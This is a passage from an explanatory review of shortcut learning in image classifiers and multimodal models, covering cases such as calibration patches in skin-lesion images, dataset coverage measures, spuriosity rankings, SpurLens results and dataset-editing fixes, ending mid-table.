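Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues, tested how the ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores, which led to more false alarms on benign moles. The likely coverage gap is benign moles with ink, because doctors have less reason to mark a mole that doesn't worry them. Confirming this would require counting the marked moles in the training set.

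Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a cue that caused the more dangerous error of missing a cancer. In pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive, the coloured patches that photographers use to calibrate colour appeared with 46% of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones, which left a gap in coverage.

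Earlier researchers had reported that classifiers relied on these patches, so Nauta and colleagues went straight to editing images. After training a standard network, they used a generative model to replace the patches with artificial skin, and they pasted patches beside malignant lesions. They also tried to fix the network by painting the patches out of the training images and retraining it. In the table, specificity is the share of benign lesions that the network labels benign, and sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that it labels malignant.

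| Test pictures | Measure | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same, patch removed | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no patch | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same, patch inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The original network missed about four in five cancers when a patch appeared beside them. Covering the same spot with artificial skin had little effect, so the patch itself caused the misses, rather than the loss of what it covered.

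A warning sign was visible in the ordinary test set without any explanation method. The original network's specificity was 0.750 overall, but 0.999 on pictures with a patch and 0.537 on pictures without one. Removing the patches lowered the first figure from 0.999 to 0.788, so the patches themselves explain a little under half of the difference. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the lesions with patches also tended to be easier to recognise as benign.

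Retraining the network on images with the patches painted out worked for benign lesions, but it still missed nearly half of the cancers that had a patch beside them. Painting out the patches removed the misleading examples, benign lesions with a patch, but added no malignant lesions with one. The training images now contained no patches, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that this made the network's answers unreliable. Adding malignant training images with patches would address the gap more directly.

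The study used no pictures from another clinic. The sensitivity of 0.191 therefore shows how much a patch can affect this network, but not how many cancers the network would miss in practice, which depends on how often patches appear beside them. Rulers may be another shortcut. They are more common in the malignant pictures, and in a few pictures where the editing happened to cover a ruler's markings with artificial skin, the predicted probability of cancer fell.

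### Counterfactuals without a generative model

When a generative model edits a radiograph to explain a classifier, it can be hard to tell whether the changes reflect the classifier or the generative model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the material for each edit from real images.

1. The software finds the most similar scan, pixel by pixel, among the training scans that the classifier labelled "tumour".
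2. It looks up a minimal set of pixels in that scan that keeps the label "tumour" when everything else is masked. The researchers compute these sets in advance.
3. It places a small rectangle on the first scan and moves each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value in the set.
4. If the label doesn't change, it takes larger steps, and then tries a larger rectangle.

The user can choose where the rectangle goes. The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans that a classifier had labelled tumour-free. The best version changed the label of 85% of them while staying within a limit on visible change, which the two generative methods mostly exceeded. On skin lesions, it changed 67% of the labels under a looser limit, and the generative methods changed more labels when larger edits were allowed. One generative method's pictures were oddly alike, which suggests that it had found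 a single change that worked on almost any image.

Editing scans without a generator removes one source of doubt, but such small edits could still be adversarial noise. This is less likely because the edits borrow values from real scans and stay inside one region. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether their edits also changed a second network's label, which would have been useful. They argue that an edit need not look like real disease, because an audit should expose a classifier that detects a tumour after a harmless change. That is reasonable, but such an edit doesn't show whether the fault comes from a gap in the training data or from a general sensitivity to small changes.

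The method also works only from "healthy" to "diseased", with values taken from diseased pictures. A coloured patch that signals "benign" would not be among those values, so an auditor would have to suspect the patch and put the rectangle over it. Kelly and colleagues report no confirmed shortcut and no test on outside data, and they leave to future work whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

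### How the cases came to light

In most of these cases, someone who knew how the images had been collected could have identified the likely shortcut before computing a heatmap. The two sources of COVID-19 images, the unequal pneumonia rates, the surgeon's ink and the calibration patches were all either documented or visible. The best example of a less obvious shortcut is the shoulders in the COVID-19 radiographs, which the researchers first suspected from a heatmap and then confirmed by editing the images.

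The cases are also selected for success. A researcher who finds a shortcut can publish it, while one whose heatmaps highlight the lungs will probably conclude that the network is sound, even if it isn't. Published cases therefore can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut. Estimating that would require classifiers chosen only because they had failed at a second hospital, and a count of how many of those failures the explanations could account for. Even this would leave out shortcuts like the chest tube, which don't necessarily cause failures there.

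## From an explanation to a measured gap in the dataset

Suppose an auditor's heatmap for "wok" highlights the food. There are three possible causes, so the heatmap alone doesn't establish that the training set needs more empty woks. Empty woks may be missing from the training set. They may be there, but the network relies on the food because it is easier to learn. Or the heatmap may be misleading, and the network doesn't need the food at all. An auditor can tell these apart by editing the food out of the pictures, counting the empty woks, and retraining.

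| Cause | Label after removing the food | Empty woks in the training set | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pictures | usually changes | none or very few | new empty woks help |
| Easier cue | usually changes | a fair number | giving the existing empty woks more weight helps |
| Misleading heatmap | usually stays the same | any number | makes little difference |

The edit is a sensible first step because it takes little work. If the label stays the same in most pictures, the network can recognise the pan without the food, whatever the heatmap shows. If the label changes, the auditor has to count. Retraining takes the most work, but it tests the proposed cause directly.

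In practice, the problems of missing pictures and an easier cue overlap. In the invented dataset, for example, the 200 empty woks are enough for a model to learn from but easy for it to ignore. A developer needs to know whether the existing pictures are enough or someone has to find new ones.

### Counting combinations of class and context

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a general way to find combinations that have too few examples. A pattern gives each attribute either a value or an X, which stands for any value. The coverage of a pattern P is the number of items that match it, and P is covered if

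coverage(P) ≥ τ

The user chooses the threshold τ. Asudeh and colleagues cite a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 and a recommendation of 20 to 50 for small subgroups.

Their measure leaves out the class label. An audit for shortcuts has to include it as an attribute, because a dataset can have thousands of empty vessels and no empty woks. Suppose that the auditor also records where each picture was taken, and that only 5 of the 50 frying pans with noodles are outdoors. With τ = 30, the pattern (frying pan, noodles, outdoors) is uncovered. Replacing one value at a time with X gives three broader patterns:

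- (frying pan, noodles, X), with 50 pictures
- (frying pan, X, outdoors), with 120
- (X, noodles, outdoors), with 90

All three are covered, so the original pattern is what Asudeh and colleagues call a maximal uncovered pattern, the broadest description of that gap. Every subdivision of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so reporting only the maximal ones shortens the list. The list still had several thousand entries for 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50. Someone who knows the subject then has to discard the combinations that are impossible or don't matter.

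To test whether such gaps cause mistakes, Asudeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on criminal records to predict who had reoffended. It was 76% accurate overall. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, it predicted correctly for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in a test set. Accuracy for this group rose as the researchers put records back, but the gains slowed at around 40 records. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The figure of 40 is only a rough guide, because each woman in the test set changes the group's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

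A threshold on the count also ignores how unevenly a feature is spread across the classes. The 50 frying pans with noodles pass a threshold of 30, even though noodles appear with woks 16 times as often. Every group in Waterbirds would pass a threshold of 50, yet a standard network did far worse on one of them than on average. An auditor therefore needs to compare the share of pictures with food across the classes as well as check the number in each cell.

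### Tagging the pictures

Photographs rarely come with a tag for "food" or "no food". Software can add one, but its errors matter most for the rare groups that an auditor is looking for. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, ran a gender classifier on 3,000 face photographs, of which 20 showed women. It was 96.5% accurate, but only 8% of the faces it labelled female were women. These figures imply that it labelled 100 faces female, including 92 men, and missed 12 of the 20 women. Labelling every face male would have been 99.3% accurate and found no women. An auditor who trusted the classifier's tags would count 100 women and conclude that the group passed a threshold of 50.

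People make fewer such errors but cost more. To show that a group is covered, they need to find only τ examples. To show that it isn't, they have to rule out almost the whole dataset. Mousavi and colleagues reduce the work by asking about up to 50 pictures at once, for example "Is there at least one woman in this set?" A "no" rules out all 50. After a "yes", the software splits the set in half and asks again. For N pictures, with n in each question, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

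N/n + τ log n

The method needed 221 questions for the 3,000 faces, whereas checking each face separately would have taken 3,000. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training pictures of woks, so if none showed an empty wok, 26 questions would be enough to establish that.

Mousavi and colleagues also created gaps on purpose. They trained a network to tell open eyes from closed ones, using 26,480 pictures of people without glasses. It was 91.5% accurate overall but only 81% accurate for people with glasses. The difference shrank as they added 20 to 100 pictures with glasses to each class, so the missing pictures were clearly causing mistakes. But when they trained a gender classifier only on Caucasian faces, its accuracy on Black faces was just one point below its overall accuracy. A missing group is therefore a reason to test the network on that group, but the network may still be accurate without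 those pictures.

### Two empty woks in the validation set

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If 4% of woks are empty, a typical validation set contains

50 × 0.04 = 2

empty woks. A network that fails on both loses four percentage points on "wok" and 0.004 points on ImageNet as a whole. Even the four points would be easy to overlook, since a standard ResNet-50 often mislabels woks anyway.

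Two pictures are also too few to measure anything. A network that recognises 70% of empty woks would still fail on both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). And if someone draws 50 woks at random, the chance that none of them is empty is

0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13%

Measuring accuracy on empty woks to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 images of them. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 2,500 wok images, so it is much quicker to search for empty woks deliberately.

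The same 4% of the training set would be about 52 pictures, enough to pass a threshold of 50. So the training set could meet a reasonable standard of coverage while the validation set was nearly useless for checking the result.

### Ranking a class by its spurious features

One way to find the exceptions is to sort them to the end of a list. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended Singla and Feizi's audit to all of ImageNet and used the spurious features they found to rank the pictures in each class. A picture's spuriosity is the average, over the class's spurious features, of

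(activation in this picture − mean activation in the class) / standard deviation in the class

Suppose "wok" has two spurious features, food and steam. In one picture, the food feature's activation is 0.5. The class mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the feature scores −3, or three standard deviations below the mean. The steam feature scores −1. The picture's spuriosity is the average of the two scores, −2, which puts it near the bottom of the class ranking, where an auditor would look for empty woks.

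However, the ranking is relative. If every wok in the dataset is full, the lowest-ranked picture still shows a full wok, so someone has to look at it before deciding whether the dataset has any empty woks.

Wang and colleagues then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of 357 classes. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points. This probably understates the problem for rare groups, because if only two of the 50 wok images show an empty wok, eight of the ten lowest-ranked images would still show food.

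The models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias depends far more on the training data than on the training method. This is reasonable, but the bias could come from missing pictures or from pictures that are present but outnumbered.

Their retraining experiment helps to separate the two. They retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class. The gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, whereas retraining the layer on 100 random images per class did not close it. The researchers added no images and left the networks' internal features unchanged, so for many classes the exceptions must already have been in the training set, and the networks had made too little use of them. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the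 networks got worse at typical images, since overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The result is an average over 357 classes, so it doesn't settle the question for woks.

In about 16% of the classes, the models did worse when the spurious features were present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54 points lower on the high-ranked images. Many of these show a whole car, and ImageNet has separate classes for cars. In the five most extreme classes, 80% of the validation images in the top tenth of the ranking contained several objects, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. Low accuracy on a group of images can therefore come from ambiguous labels, which adding more images of the same kind would not fix.

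### Searching for groups of mistakes

Tables and rankings require a suspected feature. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from the classifier's mistakes. Their software uses a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases as comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. It then sorts the pictures into clusters according to

P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(true label | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)]^γ

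A picture fits a cluster well if it looks like the other members and shares their true label and predicted label. A larger γ gives more weight to the labels and less to appearance. Finally, the software searches for the phrase whose embedding best matches what sets the cluster apart from the rest of its class. Ideally, one cluster would contain woks that the classifier labelled "frying pan", and its phrase would be something like "empty pan".

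Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems in which they knew which subset the classifier failed on. In some, the subset was rare in the training data. In others, the label was correlated with another feature, or the subset had many wrong labels. Domino found only 36% of the subsets, though this was more than earlier methods found. For subsets that involved a correlation, which are the closest to shortcuts, the much simpler method of grouping images by true label and predicted label did better on natural images. An auditor who suspects a shortcut might therefore do as well by looking through, for example, all the images of woks that the classifier labelled "frying pan".

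Domino also doesn't report why a subset fails. If it finds a cluster of empty woks, the auditor still has to count them in the training set.

### Checking explanations against dataset statistics

If explanations reveal problems in a dataset, the features they identify should be unevenly distributed in it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*. Their software, UMO, uses a generative model to find edits that change a classifier's answer while CLIP still assigns the picture to the same class. It then uses CLIP to match the edits with words from a list of attributes.

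They first planted shortcuts in classifiers trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For example, they trained a gender classifier on 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women, and only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. UMO ranked "smiling" first. For an age classifier with a planted shortcut based on bangs (a fringe), it ranked "bangs" second, behind "brown hair". The researchers checked CelebA and found that 85.82% of the brown-haired faces had the label "young", so they concluded that UMO had found a second, unplanned shortcut.

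That percentage needs a comparison, which they don't provide. If 85% of all the faces in CelebA were labelled "young", brown hair would be almost uncorrelated with age.

They also diagnosed age and gender classifiers trained on all of CelebA and counted how often each classifier's top ten attributes occurred with each label. They report that every attribute was unevenly distributed, but their standard is loose. Straight hair, narrow eyes and black hair were about equally common in pictures labelled male and female, but the researchers counted them as imbalanced because most of the men lacked them. Most people lack most attributes, so many attributes that are useless for telling the labels apart would pass this test. The researchers also didn't count the attributes that UMO had ranked low. If those are just as uneven, the agreement between the explanations and the dataset means little.

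Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, used explanations to compare two datasets of private and public photographs. Their software describes a picture in words, reduces the description to tags, and subtracts up to three tags from the picture's embedding:

new embedding = picture's embedding − direction of the tags

Tags counted as an explanation if the classifier's answer changed from "private" to "public". The software then grouped the explanations by topic. For the PrivacyAlert dataset, the explanations mostly concerned nudity, sexual material and intimate moments. For VISPR, they also included documents, phones and cars with visible number plates.

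Baia and Cavallaro conclude that PrivacyAlert is biased towards one theme. This is plausible, and it would suggest a coverage gap for private pictures such as passports. But they explained only the private pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, so any passports it labelled public would not appear among the topics. The tags can also be incomplete. In one case, the software described six people around a table but left the people out of the tags. Sorting a sample of PrivacyAlert's private pictures by subject would test for the gap better.

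### Comparing the classes without a classifier

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave the classifier out and compare the pictures in two classes directly. Their model splits each picture's internal code w into two parts:

w ≈ c + s

Here c holds what the two classes have in common, and s holds what is specific to one of them. During training, a second network predicts each picture's class from c, and the model adjusts c until those predictions fail. Swapping the s parts of a healthy brain scan and one with a tumour then adds a tumour to the first and removes the one in the second. A separate classifier, used only for evaluation, changed its label for 95% of the scans when the model added a tumour and for 91% when it removed one.

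This approach suits an audit of the data because it can show a difference between the classes that one classifier ignores but the next might learn. However, it doesn't show which differences a given classifier relies on, and it can't separate disease from shortcuts. If every scan with a tumour carried a hospital tag, the tag would be specific to that class, and the model would probably move it along with the tumour. He and Gori did not test a planted shortcut, and they acknowledge that their method can't establish causes. An auditor could use it to list the differences between the classes, then edit them one at a time to see which change the classifier's label.

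### A brambling without an orange chest

Most of the explanations so far concern features that are in the picture, but a counterfactual can also show what a picture lacks. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) generates counterfactuals by changing only a few of the features that a network has learned. In one example, the network had labelled an ImageNet photograph of a brambling, a small finch, as a "junco", another small bird. To get the right label, the software gave the bird an orange chest, a blue-grey head and slightly different feathers. A heatmap could not have marked the orange chest, because the original picture didn't have one.

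Motzkus and colleagues describe the photograph as an apparently rare case of its class and conclude that the dataset or the model needs to change. They did not count how many of ImageNet's bramblings lack an orange chest, so the cause could be a coverage gap, or the network could rely too much on the chest despite plenty of exceptions in the training data. Their image generator was also trained on ImageNet, so the orange chest may be what it produces for a typical brambling.

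The chest is a core feature, unlike the food in a wok. An auditor who tabulated class only against context would miss this gap, so it helps to also tabulate variations in the object itself, such as plumage or viewing angle.

### Groups that no picture shows

A group that is missing from both the training images and the audit images can't appear in any heatmap, ranking or cluster of mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, which is usually true of a randomly split dataset. If nobody photographed a wok hanging on a wall, further analysis of the same pictures won't reveal the classifier's accuracy on such woks.

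A table of class against context does a little better. It can show the lack of woks without food as an empty cell, as long as the dataset contains woks and also contains other vessels without food. But it has no column for a context that nobody thought to list. An image generator could supply the missing picture, but only if someone asks for it or the search happens to find it.

The missing contexts therefore have to come from outside the dataset. An auditor can ask the people who will use the classifier where they keep and use their woks, or photograph woks in those places. Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise advise users of Domino to keep testing their classifiers on representative, accurately labelled pictures.

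## Large pretrained and multimodal models

An obvious remedy for a dataset that lacks empty woks is to train on so many pictures that some are bound to include them. Many image systems now start with a network pretrained on a very large collection, often gathered from the web. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller set for a particular task. A pretrained network that many other systems build on is called a foundation model. Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, can also answer written questions about a picture.

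### More pictures and more labels

Neuhaus and colleagues tested pretrained networks on Spurious ImageNet, their collection of photographs that show a spurious feature of a class without the object itself. A score of 1 means a network always ranks real examples of the class above these photographs. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes instead of 1,000.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
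|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

For ConvNeXt-L, pretraining on the larger collection cut the share of comparisons that came out wrong from about 20% to 9%. The share would have been 6% without fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes, so the fine-tuning undid part of the gain.

The extra labels may matter as much as the extra pictures. "Flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus" are classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on it can label an empty feeder "bird feeder" instead of "hummingbird". Adding more pictures had mixed effects. A ResNet-50 also trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, compared with 0.851 for one trained on ImageNet alone. But 300 million additional pictures helped raise an EfficientNet-B7's score from about 0.83 to 0.91.

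Some classes remained strongly affected even after training on ImageNet-21k. For example, US flags still triggered "flagpole", even though ImageNet-21k has a separate label for flags, and shopfronts still triggered "bookshop". The test covers only features that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet, so it can show whether those shortcuts weaken, but it can't detect new ones that a larger dataset might introduce.

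### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Much pretraining uses no class labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to turn two random crops of the same picture into similar lists of numbers, called representations. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. Developers can then train a small classifier on the representations.

These models have no class score for a heatmap to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explained why a model treats two pictures as similar:

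similarity = Σₖ (number k for picture 1) × (number k for picture 2)

BiLRP uses LRP to divide each number in a picture's representation among the picture's regions. It then multiplies the shares from two pictures to get a value for every pair of regions, one from each picture. For example, if two pictures of garbage trucks have the representations (3, 1) and (4, 1), their similarity is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. If the first number comes entirely from a logo in each picture and the second entirely from the truck, the two logos account for 12 of the 13.

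BiLRP explanations showed that CLIP matched two images of garbage trucks by the lettering in a corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks themselves. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

To test whether this affects classifiers built on the models, Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a logo onto every truck picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes, so the presence of a person no longer helped predict the species. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes an ordinary network trained on labels for comparison.

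| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results match the explanations well, since only CLIP lost much accuracy. The fish results match them less well, because CLIP's explanation highlighted faces but its accuracy fell only slightly more than that of the network trained with labels.

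Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. A model can match two crops of an image using only a person in the middle of it, and lettering and faces help it match an image with its caption. This explanation is plausible for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, but less clear for CLIP, because CLIP was also trained on a different set of images. If Kauffmann and colleagues are right, a developer could add many photographs of fish and still get a model that represents fish poorly.

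A shortcut in a foundation model can spread to the systems built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images. Most of the negative X-rays came from the NIH, while the other negatives and all the positives came from an online collection. The classifier got every NIH image right but labelled 40% of the online collection's negative images as COVID-19. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive images to writing that appeared on both. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP and calls such widely used models a "single point of failure".

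The 40% figure comes from only 25 images, and the foundation model may not be its only cause. Of the 2,720 negative training images, 2,552 came from the NIH, so a classifier built on any model could have performed better by recognising the source. The truck test is better evidence that shortcuts pass from one model to the next.

Some shortcuts of this kind involve fine image detail rather than an object and its surroundings. Some factories use models that learn only from pictures of flawless products and flag anything that looks different. For one simple model, LRP heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, with some relevance in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues split the relevance into coarse and fine detail and found that the background part came from fine, noise-like detail. When they switched to a way of shrinking pictures that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the model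 missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though picture quality improved.

### How SpurLens works

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in multimodal models for a given target object, such as a bowl.

1. The language model GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with the object, then answers questions that filter out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object.
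2. An object detector that can search for anything the user names scores every picture for each remaining cue.
3. For each cue, the software takes the 50 or 100 highest-scoring pictures and the same number of lowest-scoring ones.
4. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in each picture.
5. The software compares the share of "yes" answers between the two sets and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

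The procedure runs separately on pictures that contain the object and pictures that don't, which gives two measures:

recognition gap = "yes" rate with the cue − "yes" rate without it, when the object is present

hallucination gap = "yes" rate with the cue − "yes" rate without it, when the object is absent

A large recognition gap means that the model misses objects when the cue is absent. A large hallucination gap means that the cue makes the model report objects that aren't there, so the cue is a harmful spurious feature.

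The filter may remove some of the most important cues. It drops a cue if GPT-4 answers that almost all examples of the object come with it, or that the two are nearly always found together. One of the sample answers in the instructions treats trains and railways as inseparable. If GPT-4 answered that nearly all woks contain food, SpurLens would never test food as a cue for woks.

### Results for five multimodal models

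The table shows average "yes" rates on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. The models are Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) and GPT-4o-mini. The newest is Qwen3.5, from February 2026.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
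| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5 looks best here, but on 100 ImageNet classes it had the highest hallucination rate of the five models when the cue was present (18.8%, compared with 1.9% without it). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

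Part of each recognition gap is due to chance, because SpurLens keeps the largest of many differences. When the researchers sorted the COCO pictures at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, that gap averaged between 8.4 and 10.6 points for the four models they checked. The real gaps for those models were 14.8 to 20.4 points, so chance alone could produce gaps about half the size of the real ones. On a smaller set of 15 ImageNet classes, Qwen2-VL's gap of 5.9 points was hardly larger than the 5.3 points from random sorting.

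The hallucinations are less likely to be due to chance, because in a separate test Qwen2-VL reported the absent object in only 3.1% of randomly chosen COCO pictures from the same broad category, such as kitchen items.

For one of the later GPT-5 models, Hosseini and colleagues report only recognition gaps on the 15 ImageNet classes. The "yes" rate for gymnastic horizontal bars was 22.7 percentage points higher with a foam pit in the picture, while the largest gap for seat belts was 2.0 points. These figures don't show how larger models released since would perform.

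### Bowls, cups and their contents

COCO has labels for bowls and cups but not for woks or frying pans. The table gives the strongest cue for each model and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Bowl, recognition | Cup, recognition | Bowl, hallucination | Cup, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | granola, 27.3 | spoon, 24.3 | pudding, 17.3 | tea, 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | granola, 15.3 | tea, 18.6 | candy, 22.3 | fruit, 64.0 |
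| Llama-3.2 | granola, 15.3 | table, 18.7 | pudding, 27.7 | tea, 33.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | granola, 19.7 | coaster, 24.7 | vegetable, 26.3 | tea, 25.0 |

This resembles the wok problem. Food or drink was the strongest cue in most cases. But SpurLens compares different photographs, not edited versions of the same one, so some of the recognition gap could come from how large the bowl appears. Pictures of granola are often close-ups in which the bowl looks large, while a bowl in a picture without food may be a small object on a shelf.

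The hallucination figures may include some real cups that nobody labelled, because tea is usually in a cup and COCO's labels are incomplete. Hosseini and colleagues left out three kinds of object, including dining tables, because they often appeared in pictures without being labelled.

Another of their experiments avoids both problems by removing the parts of each picture that contain the object before the model processes them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO pictures with the strongest cues, compared with 15.1% of those with the weakest. The missing parts may have raised both figures, but they don't easily explain the difference.

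### Older benchmarks

Large models seem to have overcome some well-known shortcuts. Classifiers trained on the CelebA face photographs often recognise fewer than half of the blond men as blond, because most blond people in the training set are women. Qwen2-VL got 96.6% of them right without any training for this task. Its accuracy was lowest for women who aren't blond, at 74.8%, although Hosseini and colleagues point out that CelebA's hair labels are unreliable.

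Qwen2-VL did less well on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It correctly answered that a land bird was not a waterbird in 96.0% of pictures with a land background but only 64.0% with a water background. The lower figure is close to the 60.0% that a standard network trained on Waterbirds scored on its worst group. Qwen2-VL never trained on that dataset's unbalanced pictures, so it must have learned the link between water and waterbirds elsewhere, or the pasting caused its errors.

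*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 multimodal models on 124 kinds of shortcut, using multiple-choice questions about real and generated images. The best closed model answered only 37.1% correctly. The questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, so this score shows that models fail on the same images, but it doesn't measure how often they fail in normal use.

### When the training data are closed

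Developers often keep the training data of large models secret, so an auditor can't count the pictures of empty woks or retrain the model with more of them. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training pictures, and it released neither for GPT-4o-mini. An auditor can compute heatmaps, including BiLRP's, from a model's weights, but without the weights can only change the picture or the question and compare the answers.

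An audit may show that a model fails on empty woks without showing whether the training data lacks pictures of them or the model relies on an easier cue. For models trained on web pictures, an easier cue is often the more likely cause. Online shops usually photograph woks empty, so the data probably includes such pictures. The auditor can report the weakness on empty woks, but should describe a gap in the data only as a possible cause.

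Edited images help show which parts of a picture influence a model's answer. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* describes an audit of CLIP that compares original photographs with copies with the people blacked out, to separate the effect of the person from that of the background. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses image generators to break up pairs of objects that often appear together, and measures how much these pairs lead multimodal models to misjudge what is in an image.

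An auditor could photograph woks and frying pans, each with and without noodles, and ask the model about every picture in several wordings. New photographs are safer than public ones because the model may have seen the public ones in training.

Asking a multimodal model to explain its answer is easier, but the explanation is more output from the same network and may not match what determined the answer. A shortcut can also affect the explanation. For example, a model that infers a bowl from the presence of pudding may describe a bowl that isn't there. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL for detailed descriptions of COCO pictures that lacked a target object, it mentioned the object in 8.8% of the pictures with the strongest cues for it and 1.4% of those with the weakest.

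Warning a model about a cue doesn't reliably stop it from using the cue either. On the 15 ImageNet classes, Qwen2-VL's recognition gap was 6.2 points with a plain question and 8.1 points when the question named the strongest cue and included a warning that it proved nothing. The warning did roughly halve the model's hallucinations on Spurious ImageNet, from 9.5% to 4.8%. These results are only indirect evidence about explanations, because the researchers measured the model's answers, not its stated reasons. But an auditor can test a stated reason directly. If the model writes that it recognised a wok by its curved wall, the auditor can edit out the noodles, leave the wall alone and ask again.

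## Ways of correcting a shortcut

Once an audit has shown that a classifier needs noodles to recognise a wok, its developers can change the training pictures, the training loss, or the trained network itself. The choice depends largely on which labels they have. Some methods require an outline of the noodles in every picture, and others require at least a few pictures of empty woks, which the dataset may not contain.

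### Collecting the missing group

The most direct correction is to photograph the missing groups. In the hypothetical table of woks and frying pans, adding 600 empty woks and 900 frying pans with noodles would put noodles in exactly half the images of each class, so they would no longer predict the label. The developer has to know which groups are missing, but doesn't need masks or access to the network.

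Pictures added to correct one shortcut can introduce another. If all 600 pictures of empty woks came from online shops, their white backgrounds would predict "wok". The dataset would also need pictures of frying pans from those shops, so that a white background didn't distinguish the two classes. For the same reason, every hospital in a COVID-19 study should supply both positive and negative cases.

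Deleting pictures until the groups are equal in size requires no new ones, but it would leave only 200 of the 2,000 photographs, 50 from each group. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that deleting the pictures with an unwanted cue removes everything else a network could have learned from them.

### SPIRE: adding and removing objects

Editing existing images can add examples to a group that has too few, without new photographs. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SPIRE, which uses the same kind of edit to find and correct a shortcut. The paper's classifier, trained on COCO, detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without. In pictures that showed both, covering the people changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the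 time.

SPIRE corrects a shortcut like this by adding edited pictures until people are as common with rackets as without them. The table shows how this works for 200 pictures in which 90% of those with a person also show a racket.

| Group | Original pictures | Edited pictures added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
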